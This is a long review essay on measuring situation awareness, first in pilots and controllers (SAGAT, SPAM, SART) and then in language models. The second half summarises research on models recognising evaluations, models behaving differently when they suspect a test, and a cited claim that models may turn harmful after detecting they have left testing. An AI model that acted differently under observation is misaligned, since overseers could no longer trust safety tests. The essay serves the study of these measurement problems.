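Human-factors researchers have been interrupting pilots with questions since the late 1980s, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and for most of that time they have argued about what the answers show. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies, and counted 38 measurement tools, most of which have little evidence behind them. With some tools, operators answer factual questions. With others, operators rate their own awareness, an expert watches and rates them, or researchers record something physical such as eye movements.

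### SAGAT: freezing the simulation

The best-studied tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley proposed in 1988. The researcher first analyzes the job's goals, as Endsley's account requires, and lists the facts that each decision depends on. For example, keeping two aircraft apart involves deciding whether to turn one of them, which depends on their altitudes, whether their paths converge, and how much time is left. The researcher then turns these facts into questions at all three of Endsley's levels.

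A controller then handles simulated traffic that includes the two airliners flying towards each other, 40 nautical miles apart. Forty seconds later, at a moment she could not predict, the simulation stops and her screens go blank. She answers a batch of questions, then the simulation resumes from where it stopped. The researcher compares her answers with the simulator's record.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
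|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | What altitude is each aircraft at? | 35,000 feet |
| 2, comprehension | Which aircraft are in conflict? | These two |
| 3, projection | If nobody acts, how long before they lose separation? | 1 minute 40 seconds |

Researchers usually allow a margin of error, so "a minute and a half" might count as correct for the last question. They repeat the procedure over many freezes and controllers. If controllers correctly answer 90 percent of the questions about altitude but only 40 percent of the questions about time, the designers know the display should make the time easier to see.

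The blank screens stop the controller from reading off the altitude. The freezes are timed randomly because a controller who knew when the next one was coming could memorise the screen just before it. Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes in each scenario, 3 to 6 minutes apart, with none in the first 3 minutes. Each should last no more than 2 minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

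Researchers often depart from this procedure. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* (2022), pilots in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six freezes, turning away from the displays to write. The freezes came at fixed points and could last 5 minutes. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training* (2026) tested medical trainees on a trauma case and stopped it at minutes 3, 7 and 11. The pauses took up 6 of the 14 minutes, leaving the trainees only about 2 minutes of work between freezes.

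Both studies also added all the answers into one total, which SAGAT's guidelines advise against. A total hides which level failed, and using one assumes that the questions all measure the same thing. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* (2025), which scored 40 nurses on four items, gives reason to doubt that assumption. Perception of the environment was scored correct for 52.5 percent of the nurses, perception of the patient for 50 percent, comprehension for 62.5 percent and projection for 67.5 percent. If a nurse's four results were unrelated, about 11 percent of the nurses would get all four right, and 10 percent did. So on average, getting one item right was almost no help in predicting whether a nurse would get the others right.

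That is one small study, but Moens and colleagues cite another, of nursing students, in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Alpha measures how far people's answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7 before they add the answers into a single score. With a low alpha, SAGAT can still show that controllers tend to miss a particular altitude, but it is harder to say that one controller has "more situation awareness" than another.

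### Memory, interruption and hints

With the screens blank, a controller has to answer from memory, so SAGAT might be a memory test. People lose most unrehearsed information from working memory within about half a minute. If SAGAT depended on working memory, answers given late in a freeze should be worse than early ones. In her 1995 paper on measurement, Endsley tested pilots in simulated air combat and found no such decline. They could still answer 5 to 6 minutes after the freeze began. She concluded that they held the situation in a more lasting form, organised by their mental models.

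This result is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out that the pilots forgot some information in the first few seconds, before they reached the first question. Endsley later looked for studies linking SAGAT scores to working memory and found no support for a link, which also supports her position.

Testing memory can also underrate experts. Stanton and colleagues argue that the better a person understands a situation, the more economical their picture of it becomes. An experienced controller may check two altitudes, see that the aircraft will pass safely, and forget the numbers because she no longer needs them. A novice who is still worrying about the pair may remember both and so score higher at level 1. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking only about facts that matter at the moment of the freeze, but they have to write the questions before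 they know exactly when the freeze will happen.

In 1995, Sarter and Woods also objected that stopping the task may disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure, and that the questions may act as reminders. Suppose a controller has not noticed that two flights are converging. If the researcher asks her which flights are in conflict, she might work it out from the positions she remembers and get credit for something she did not know before the question. She will probably also watch that pair more closely when the task resumes.

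The usual reply is that freezes don't harm performance, and Endsley found 11 studies that tested this, none of which reported a harmful effect on performance or workload. But a reminder is more likely to improve a controller's performance than to harm it, so a study looking for harm could miss the problem. Asking about many different things makes any single reminder less useful. A direct test would ask half the controllers about converging flights at the first freeze, ask all of them at the second, and see whether the first group did better. Moens and colleagues also think it is unsettled whether SAGAT alters awareness.

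### SPAM: asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while their task continues and their displays stay on. Francis Durso and his colleagues developed it for operators who can look things up. A signal tells an air traffic controller, for example, that a question is waiting, and she accepts it when she is ready. The researcher then asks a question, such as which of two flights is lower, and times her answer.

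Most answers will be right because the controller can check, so response time matters more than accuracy. One controller might answer from memory in one second. Another might have forgotten the altitudes but know where to look, and answer in a second and a half. A third might need five seconds to find the two flights. SAGAT would probably mark the second and third controllers wrong, while SPAM would place the second close to the first. SPAM's scoring fits Sarter and Woods's view that quick access to the right information counts as awareness.

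A person can be slow to answer for reasons other than poor awareness. A busy controller may take longer even when she knows the traffic well, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. She can also put off the question until things are quieter, so the researcher learns less about the moments when awareness is most likely to fail. Of 15 studies that checked whether SPAM affected performance or workload, six found that it made one of them worse.

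All six findings of disruption came from studies of SPAM, and none came from the 11 studies of SAGAT. If the two methods were equally disruptive, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of all six coming from SPAM studies. Oddly, stopping the whole task, as SAGAT does, seems to disturb people less than questioning them while they do it, as SPAM does.

### How well the two methods detect differences

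Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM, meaning how often each detected a difference that the researchers expected, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 percent. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as she intended, the figure was 94 percent, which implies about 79 percent for the other 88. This suggests that SAGAT is less sensitive when researchers depart from her procedure.

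Bakdash and colleagues object to these percentages because Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant, however many others were not. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good displays and analyses 20 questions separately at the usual 5 percent level. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Endsley's standard for proper use includes analysing SAGAT by level or by question, so part of the rise to 94 percent could come from giving each study more chances to succeed. The rise could also be real, since combining all the questions into one score can hide a difference that affects only two or three of them.

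The same rule affected her figures on how well awareness predicts performance. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers she had used and found 241 reported correlations, of which only 117 were significant in the expected direction. The average of all 241 was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41 percent chance of finding any one result significant, but a 79 percent chance of finding at least one in three. Even a fairly modest relationship would therefore lead a high share of studies to report at least one significant result.

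Even 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues found 139 further associations in 14 of the papers that researchers had tested but not reported in detail. The filter also inflated SAGAT's average more than SPAM's, so Endsley's comparison of how well the two predict performance partly depends on the filter.

Moens and colleagues nevertheless recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. They acknowledge that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Those reviews, however, cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. They add that other tools may look worse partly because researchers judge them against SAGAT or the theory behind it.

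### SART and the limits of self-rating

Writing good SAGAT questions takes a long analysis of the job, and most of them are useless for a different job. A self-rating takes a minute and works anywhere. The most popular is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which R. M. Taylor developed from aircrew's own descriptions of awareness. After the task, operators rate how much it demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual score is:

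SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (2024) uses the same formula but also subtracts an amount for "other influencing factors", so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

The SART formula counts a hard task as evidence of low awareness. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* (2024), 21 pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. Their average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 with the second task. Rated demand rose by 4.4 points, which lowered the total, and rated supply rose by 1.6, which partly offset it. Rated understanding fell by only about 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The pilots mainly reported being busier. They may also have been less aware of the flight, which a SAGAT test could have shown, but the change in their SART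 scores is poor evidence of it.

A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people cannot report what they have failed to notice. An air traffic controller who has missed a conflict between aircraft may sincerely give herself the top rating, while one who has spotted it may rate herself lower because she is wondering what else she has missed.

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared self-ratings of situation awareness with scores on factual questions about the situation. According to Moens and colleagues, some studies found moderate correlations between SART, a self-rating scale, and the question-based methods, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. One study tested this more directly, using a tool that scores people's answers about the situation and also asks how sure they are of them. SART scores correlated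 positively with confidence and negatively with accuracy.

Half of the triage nurses described themselves as very or extremely confident, but only four of the 40 got all the items right. The published totals do not show whether the confident nurses were the ones who did badly. Self-ratings also depend on how things turned out, because people who have just succeeded tend to think they knew what was happening.

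Confidence is still worth measuring separately. A controller who is wrong about an altitude but unsure of it will probably check, while one who is certain has no reason to. Researchers need both the answer and the confidence rating to tell these two cases apart.

### Eyes, heartbeats and expert observers

Physiological measures can provide a continuous record without asking the person any questions. An eye-tracker can show that a pilot did not look at the altimeter for two minutes, which is strong evidence that he did not know the current reading, unless someone told him. A look at the altimeter is weaker evidence that he did know it, because a pilot can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Eye movements also provide little evidence about comprehension or projection.

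*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that compared physiological signals with the direct methods. Four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a study may test many eye measures. Heart rate correlated with SAGAT scores in two of three studies, but it also changes with workload. All three studies of electrical activity in the brain found a positive correlation with scores on factual questions, which is promising but rests on very few studies.

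Hospitals often use expert observers, who rate a surgeon or anaesthetist on a checklist of behaviour. Observers can judge whether someone communicates clearly, but they have to guess what that person knows, especially when the person is silent. On some of these checklists, observers agree less about situation awareness than about other skills.

### An independent record of the situation

To score an answer, a researcher needs to know the truth from a source other than the operator. In a simulator this is easy at level 1, because the software records every altitude. At level 2, someone has to decide what the facts mean, and experts may disagree about whether a patient is getting worse. At level 3, the operator can also change the outcome being predicted. If the question is only "Will these two aircraft lose separation?", a controller who is about to turn one of them can correctly say no, but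 a controller who has not noticed the problem may also say no. The question in the earlier table therefore begins "If nobody acts".

Moens and colleagues found information about the setting for 25 of the 38 tools. Researchers had used 21 of these in simulations and 12 in real work. Outside simulators, researchers usually have only an incomplete record to check answers against. For example, an observer in an operating theatre can ask the anaesthetist about the patient's blood pressure and compare the answer with the monitor. But if the monitor is wrong, an anaesthetist who correctly distrusts it will score lower than one who repeats its reading.

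### Keeping awareness separate from performance

Some researchers infer awareness from how well people do the job instead of asking them questions. Used alone, this approach brings back the circular reasoning that Flach warned about. At the 1995 conference, Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson presented a more careful version based on what they called "testable responses". The researcher stages an event that an aware pilot would have to respond to in a recognisable way. For example, pilots might hear over the radio that another aircraft has stopped on the runway where they are about to land. A pilot who breaks off the landing before the aircraft comes into view has almost certainly understood the message. A pilot who continues may have missed it, or heard it and expected the runway to clear in time. The method is therefore better at showing that awareness was present than that it was missing.

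A score that measures something separate from performance should sometimes diverge from it. One review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict how well athletes performed, possibly because strength and speed matter so much. This suggests that the test measures something other than success, but it doesn't show that the test measures awareness, since a useless test would also fail to predict performance.

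Automation allows a better experiment because, as Adams, Tenney and Pew pointed out in 1995, a pilot can perform well with very little awareness while the autopilot is flying. Suppose 40 pilots each monitor an autopilot that holds the altitude perfectly, so their performance is identical. The researcher freezes the simulation, asks what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next, and then restarts the simulation with a fault. If the pilots who answered correctly recover sooner, their scores cannot have measured earlier performance, which was the same for everyone. The researcher would still have to check that these pilots were not simply more experienced, and compare them with a group who had the fault but no questions, in case the pilots learned from the questions where to look.

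## How situational awareness is measured in language models

Researchers can copy a language model's conversation and question the copy while the original run continues undisturbed, whereas SAGAT has to freeze the whole simulation to question a pilot. They can also replay a scene hundreds of times with one detail changed and record every activation, neither of which is possible with a pilot. But those records don't directly show whether the model took a particular prompt for a test. If researchers ask a copy, it may think of the possibility only because they asked, much as a controller may spot a conflict only when someone asks her about it.

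### Questions about the model itself

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. They divide situational awareness into knowledge of what the model is, inferences about its present situation, and actions that fit both (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). For example, a question could ask whether the model remembers earlier conversations, or whether the message it just read came from a developer's test.

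In one of the dataset's tasks, the model must decide whether its developers are currently overseeing it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 400 questions from this task to 36 models with downloadable weights, then reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Even the mildest rewording significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 models, while some others improved. Some of the original correct answers therefore did not count as knowledge by the standard of *Taken out of context*.

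Laine and colleagues also found that scores on their dataset correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Some correlation is to be expected, because a model that has learned more in general has probably learned more about language models too. But it raises the same question Richard Pew asked about pilots, whether the new test measures anything that tests of general ability miss. The scores of 2024 models are now out of date, though researchers still use the questions.

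### Telling tests from real use

Joe Needham and colleagues tested a narrower ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The usual score for this task is the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A model can't raise its score by calling everything an evaluation, because it would then rate the real transcripts just as highly. The leading models of the time scored well above chance, and people scored 0.819.

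Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise with 500 chat transcripts and 37 open-weight models. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714. Training a base model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.07, and letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

These scores may show only that models can recognise the format of an exam. Test questions often have lettered options and a terse, impersonal style, and real requests usually don't. Nayan and colleagues therefore used another 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose vary separately, so that some real requests look like exam questions and some tests look like casual chat. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and the AUC for one version of Google's Gemma2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. Models like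 this one correctly identified over 90 percent of the tests in exam format but almost none of the real requests in the same format.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried harder to make tests resemble real use. They collected records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, a programming assistant, and had a language model summarise each job. They then ran the same jobs in a simulator, where a second model played the user and made up the result of every command. Three Claude models compared real records with simulated ones and tried to identify the tests. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

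By contrast, when the simulated job was a safety test that gave the models an opportunity to sabotage research, all three tended to identify it as a test, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. Souly and colleagues conclude that suspicion can come from the environment or the task. Assessors can make the environment more convincing, but the task is harder to disguise because real users rarely give an assistant an opportunity to sabotage research.

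All the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced its own simulated records. The other two models could in principle have used differences in style to tell the two kinds apart, although their poor results on ordinary jobs suggest that this didn't help them much.

### Tasks that require self-knowledge

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Mary Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on practical tasks. According to Uuk and colleagues, the study was designed to separate real self-knowledge from memorized training data, and the models failed the situational-awareness tasks.

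For example, an agent might have an hour's work to do on a computer where a script stops any program after ten minutes. An agent that looks for limits on itself will find the script and save its work in time. Reciting that it is a language model won't help, and the agent can't have memorised the script from its training data, because the researchers have only just written it.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have thought to look, may have found the script and misread it, or may have understood it and then made a mistake saving its work. Pritchett's staged runway event had the same limitation with pilots. The models in Phuong's study are also much less capable than current ones.

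### Unprompted remarks

These methods all ask the model whether it is being tested or give it a task that depends on the answer. To find out whether a model mentions being tested without prompting, assessors usually have another language model search its reasoning and answers for such remarks.

In Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. These figures include hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence because AISI could not see its full reasoning.

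A low count of spontaneous mentions can also mean that a model recognizes evaluations without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so counting only mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.

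According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one test. This is the highest published rate, and it comes from the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the same round of testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

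### How often real use looks like a test

A rate of 96 percent sounds like nearly perfect recognition, but it leaves out how often the model suspects a test when a real person is using it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates. It calls the rate of suspicion during tests the hit rate and the rate during real use the false-alarm rate, and measures how well the model tells them apart as

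d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

Consider two hypothetical models that each suspect they are being tested in 96 percent of tests. One also suspects a test in nearly all real uses, while the other does so in only a tenth of them. Each model does something harmful on 1 percent of the occasions when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does.

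| | Model suspicious everywhere | Model suspicious mainly in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test, during tests | 96% | 96% |
| Suspects a test, during real use | 90% | 10% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Harmful acts per 100,000 occasions in tests | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful acts per 100,000 occasions in real use | 100 | 900 |

The two models look equally safe in testing, but the tests understate the first model's rate of harm by a factor of 2.5 and the second's by a factor of 22.5. A high rate of suspicion in tests is therefore alarming only if the rate in real use is much lower. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that if real users bring the same kinds of task as assessors, the tasks will arouse the same suspicion in both settings, and the test will still represent real use reasonably well.

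d′ also makes the transcript studies easier to compare. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, Qwen3-14B's AUC of 0.714 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, and the human AUC of 0.819 to about 1.3. Both values are closer to the first imaginary model's d′ than to the second's.

The d′ calculation has to use the model's conclusion about whether it is being tested, since a model could consider that possibility in every conversation and still judge correctly nearly every time. Counting mentions of testing would then give 100 percent in both tests and real use, and a d′ of zero (strictly, undefined), even though the model distinguishes the two very well. It would be better to record the probability the model gives to being tested after it has weighed the evidence.

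#### Which studies report both rates

凤凰网科技 reports the Mythos 5.2 figure without a rate for real use, so the figure could belong to either of the imaginary models. Souly and colleagues report rates of unprompted mentions only for tests. However, they also asked models afterwards whether real Claude Code sessions had been evaluations, and the models answered yes about as often as they did for simulated versions of the same jobs. This comparison includes false alarms, but only in answers to a direct question.

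Transcript studies include real use by design, and Donnelly and colleagues also included it when they counted unprompted remarks by the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. They represented real use with WildChat, a collection of messages that real people had sent to a chatbot. The model remarked that somebody might be evaluating it in 14.0 percent of cases on HarmBench, a test made of harmful requests, and in 9.5 percent on WildChat, for a d′ of only about 0.2. Remarks that a prompt looked like a test question distinguished tests from real use better. They appeared in 44.5 percent of cases on a set of reasoning puzzles and 7.5 percent on WildChat, for a d′ of about 1.3.

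WildChat is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary use because its users were anonymous and some were trying to break the chatbot's rules. A model that classifies these conversations as tests may therefore be partly right, which makes its false-alarm rate look too high and its d′ too low.

A model can also give a correct answer for bad reasons. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation, many of the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling its targets simulated were bad. Scoring only the conclusions would count such answers as correct.

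### Activations and behaviour

Researchers can also look for recognition that a model doesn't express. They train a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations on test-like prompts from its activations on other prompts. Nayan and colleagues found that in nearly every model, linear probes separated the two kinds of prompts better than the model's own answers did. Rewording the overseer questions lowered one Gemma2 model's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but linear probes they trained on the original questions still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the reworded ones.

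This shows that rewording disturbed the answers much more than the information inside the network, but not that the model knew it was in a test. The linear probe was trained on labelled examples and could use any difference between the two sets of prompts, including subject matter, whether or not the model connected that difference with testing. Similarly, a pilot's glance at the altimeter doesn't show that the pilot took in the reading. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Viliana Devbunova showing that linear probes trained to tell benchmark questions from chat mostly detect format, although a design that varies format separately does recover some information about context.

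According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audits, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

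This scale, like the definition in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, combines recognising a test with reacting to it, so it can't measure how aware the models are. It also can't show whether awareness made them behave better or worse, which is cheema's main complaint.

#### Comparing behaviour under different descriptions

Another approach checks whether a model acts differently when a request sounds more or less like a test, without measuring awareness itself. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described the situation as real or hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5 percent of the real versions and 10.7 percent of the hypothetical ones.

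In another experiment, 35 models received harmful requests from HarmBench in several wordings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests. Telling them that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2 percent, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2 percent. Both additions probably made the models more careful. If the differences in behaviour simply measured awareness of tests, the two additions should have had opposite effects.

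The result also depended on how the researchers classified the answers. When a language model classified them, 21 of 140 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant difference. With a keyword search, only one did. Answers to harmless requests hardly differed between conditions, so the testing procedure probably did not cause the effects.

#### Do the measures agree?

If all these methods measure one underlying ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Nayan and colleagues describe three levels at which researchers can look for such an ability. Behavioural measures assess what the model writes or does, representational measures assess whether its activations differ between tests and real use, and mechanistic measures assess whether changing particular activations changes what it does.

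Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models, which makes 15 pairs, and found a significant correlation for only one pair. Models that were better at sorting transcripts, and so at spotting tests, tended to be swayed less by the wording of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79), and this held after allowing for model size. Skill at sorting transcripts was not significantly correlated with how well linear probes could separate the activations (−0.11) or with performance on the prompts that varied format separately (−0.18).

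They conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected things. The evidence supports this for their measures, but some of the weak correlations may come from noise. With about 35 models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.33 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Two tests of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.3 if 70 percent of the variation in each were noise, so their correlation would usually fall short of significance.

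Noise is a poor explanation for the transcript scores, because scores that were mostly noise would be unlikely to correlate at −0.79 with anything. It is a more plausible explanation for the scores on prompts that varied format, where even the best model was not far above chance. To separate noise from a real difference, researchers would have to give each test twice with fresh material and check whether the models kept their ranking. Testing larger models, whose scores would be further from chance, would also make the answer clearer.

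### A model trained to reveal what it doesn't say

Checking a detector of unspoken awareness requires knowing on which prompts the model is aware. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model for which they would know this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to write nothing else about that belief.

First they generated 164,470 documents about an invented company whose "X100" models follow this rule, and trained Qwen on them. This resembles the Pangolin experiment, except that the model now had to apply the description to itself, helped by a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) identifying it as an X100. They then trained it further on examples of its own reasoning, after using another language model to remove any discussion of testing or of the sign.

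How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0 percent of answers by default and in 94.3 percent when the system prompt described the task as an evaluation. When the prompt described the task as not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on every set of prompts the researchers tested this way. Without such hints, the sign was a much better indicator of some kinds of test than of others.

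| Prompts | Original model remarks that it looks like a test question | Original model remarks on an intention to evaluate it | Trained model adds the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| BBH reasoning puzzles | 44.5% | 1.5% | 63.2% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| AgentHarm harmful tasks with software tools | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, standing in for real use | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% |

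The sign distinguishes exam questions from WildChat conversations extremely well, with a d′ of about 3.8. For HarmBench, a safety test, d′ is about −0.6, meaning the model added the sign less often than in ordinary chat. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that their model responds to how test questions look, not to evidence of an evaluator's intentions. It is therefore a good testbed for studying exam recognition, but safety assessors mostly worry about models that work out why someone has sent a suspicious request.

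They then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it, using tools built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The tools included ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, compared with 0.717 for the best version of the newer Jacobian Lens and 0.632 for the best version of the Activation Oracle, which is also newer. All three were close to guessing on one of the sets.

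Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. On the BBH puzzles, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a high score there is weak evidence of awareness.

The tools may have failed partly because they targeted the concept of an evaluation, while the sign tracked resemblance to an exam. But linear probes that Donnelly and colleagues trained on remarks about test questions did no better overall, which counts against this explanation. For now, a linear probe's failure to find a sign of awareness in a model is weak evidence that the model is unaware.

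### How strong the evidence was by mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues examined how strongly studies like these support the claim that models have situational awareness. They assessed eight properties, including this one, because writers on loss of control (the risk that developers can no longer predict or steer an AI system) regard them as necessary for loss of control. They chose 19 studies, partly for their influence, and six of these dealt with situational awareness.

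Three raters independently rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a study measures the property it claims to measure. Content validity is whether it covers all of that property, and external validity is whether its results hold outside the experiment. Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient".

| Study | Construct | Content | External | Direction | Verdict on the property |
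|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024 | Caution | Caution | Caution | For | Weakly plausible |
| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | Caution | Caution | Caution | For | Weakly plausible |
| Needham and colleagues, 2025 | Insufficient | Caution | Caution | For | Speculative |
| Laine and colleagues, 2024 | Caution | Caution | Caution | Against | Weakly implausible |
| Binder and colleagues, 2024 | Caution | Caution | Caution | Against | Weakly implausible |
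| Phuong and colleagues, 2025 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Against | Highly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues treat a study's evidence as speculative if it has any "insufficient" rating. A study with mostly "caution" ratings gives weak evidence for or against a property, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings gives strong evidence. Phuong's was the only study to reach the strong level for any of the eight properties. A strong verdict also requires that no usable study point the other way, and two did, so the overall verdict on situational awareness was "weakly implausible". They stress that this verdict describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

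#### Self-knowledge or memory

Critics mainly object that studies reporting situational awareness don't separate self-knowledge from memorisation. A model may recognise a public benchmark because its questions were in the training data, and it may describe itself correctly because training taught it a stock reply. It can do both without examining itself or reasoning about its circumstances.

Memorisation is a serious objection to the claim that models can look inward, but a weaker one to the claim that they can recognise tests. A person who remembers her own name still has self-knowledge, and a model that recognises a safety test only because it has memorised the questions can still behave well for that test alone. *Taken out of context* raises a concern about almost exactly this case. An assessor who overlooked memorisation would be wrong mainly in expecting the model to recognise new tests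 too.

#### How much the verdict depends on judgement

Uuk and colleagues also worked out how the verdict would change with stricter or more lenient raters. With strict ratings it becomes "highly implausible", and with lenient ones it could become "weakly plausible". Situational awareness was the only one of the eight properties whose verdict could switch between implausible and plausible, and they recommend making it the highest priority for better methods.

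The rules help explain why the verdict is so unstable. A strict rater who rated Greenblatt's and Betley's studies "insufficient" on one criterion each would remove the only two studies that prevent a strong negative verdict. A lenient rater who accepted Needham's construct validity would add a third study in favour, but this would only make it three studies on each side, so other ratings would also have to change for the balance to become positive.

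How Uuk and colleagues classify studies as evidence for or against the property is also open to question. They count Laine's study as evidence against it, mainly because its scores correlate with general ability. That correlation is a reason to doubt the test, but not a reason to think that models are unaware. They also count the study by Binder and colleagues as evidence against, because an ability it found did not generalise robustly, although its subtitle is "Language models can learn about themselves by introspection". If they had counted these two studies as inconclusive, only Phuong's study would have supported the negative verdict.

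#### What newer results change

The assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about those systems does not support firm conclusions about more capable ones. Later models appear to recognise tests more often. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more than three times as often as Opus 4.5 when AISI asked, and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in nearly every run of one test. The failures in Phuong's study are no longer a good guide to what the strongest models can do.

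The newer studies are less helpful on validity. Nayan's experiments confirm that a model can score well by recognising the format of a test, a problem similar to memorisation. However, the open-weight models in that study are much weaker than the leading ones. The 96 percent figure is consistent with a model that distinguishes tests from real use very well, but also with one that suspects a test in every conversation. Together, these results probably reverse the direction of the 2025 verdict for the narrow ability to suspect a test, but they don't yet justify a strong verdict. Assessors would first need to record what a model concludes when given new material, both in tests and in real use.

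## Whether situational awareness explains what a model does

Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 phishing requests in a safety test, but only 90 of 100 similar requests from real users. An assessor says it refused more often in the test because it knew it was being tested. If her only evidence that it knew is the difference between 99 and 90, her explanation is circular in the way Flach described for pilots. The *AI Awareness* review cites Flach and repeats his warning for AI, saying that broadly attributing changes in behaviour to situational awareness "risks circularity in explanation". The review later discusses models that turn harmful once they detect that they have left a test, and attributes such deception directly to their awareness and goals.

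The test requests probably differed from the real ones in layout, wording and subject, and the model may have seen some of them in training. Any of these could have made the model refuse more of the test requests, even if nothing in it represented that it was being tested.

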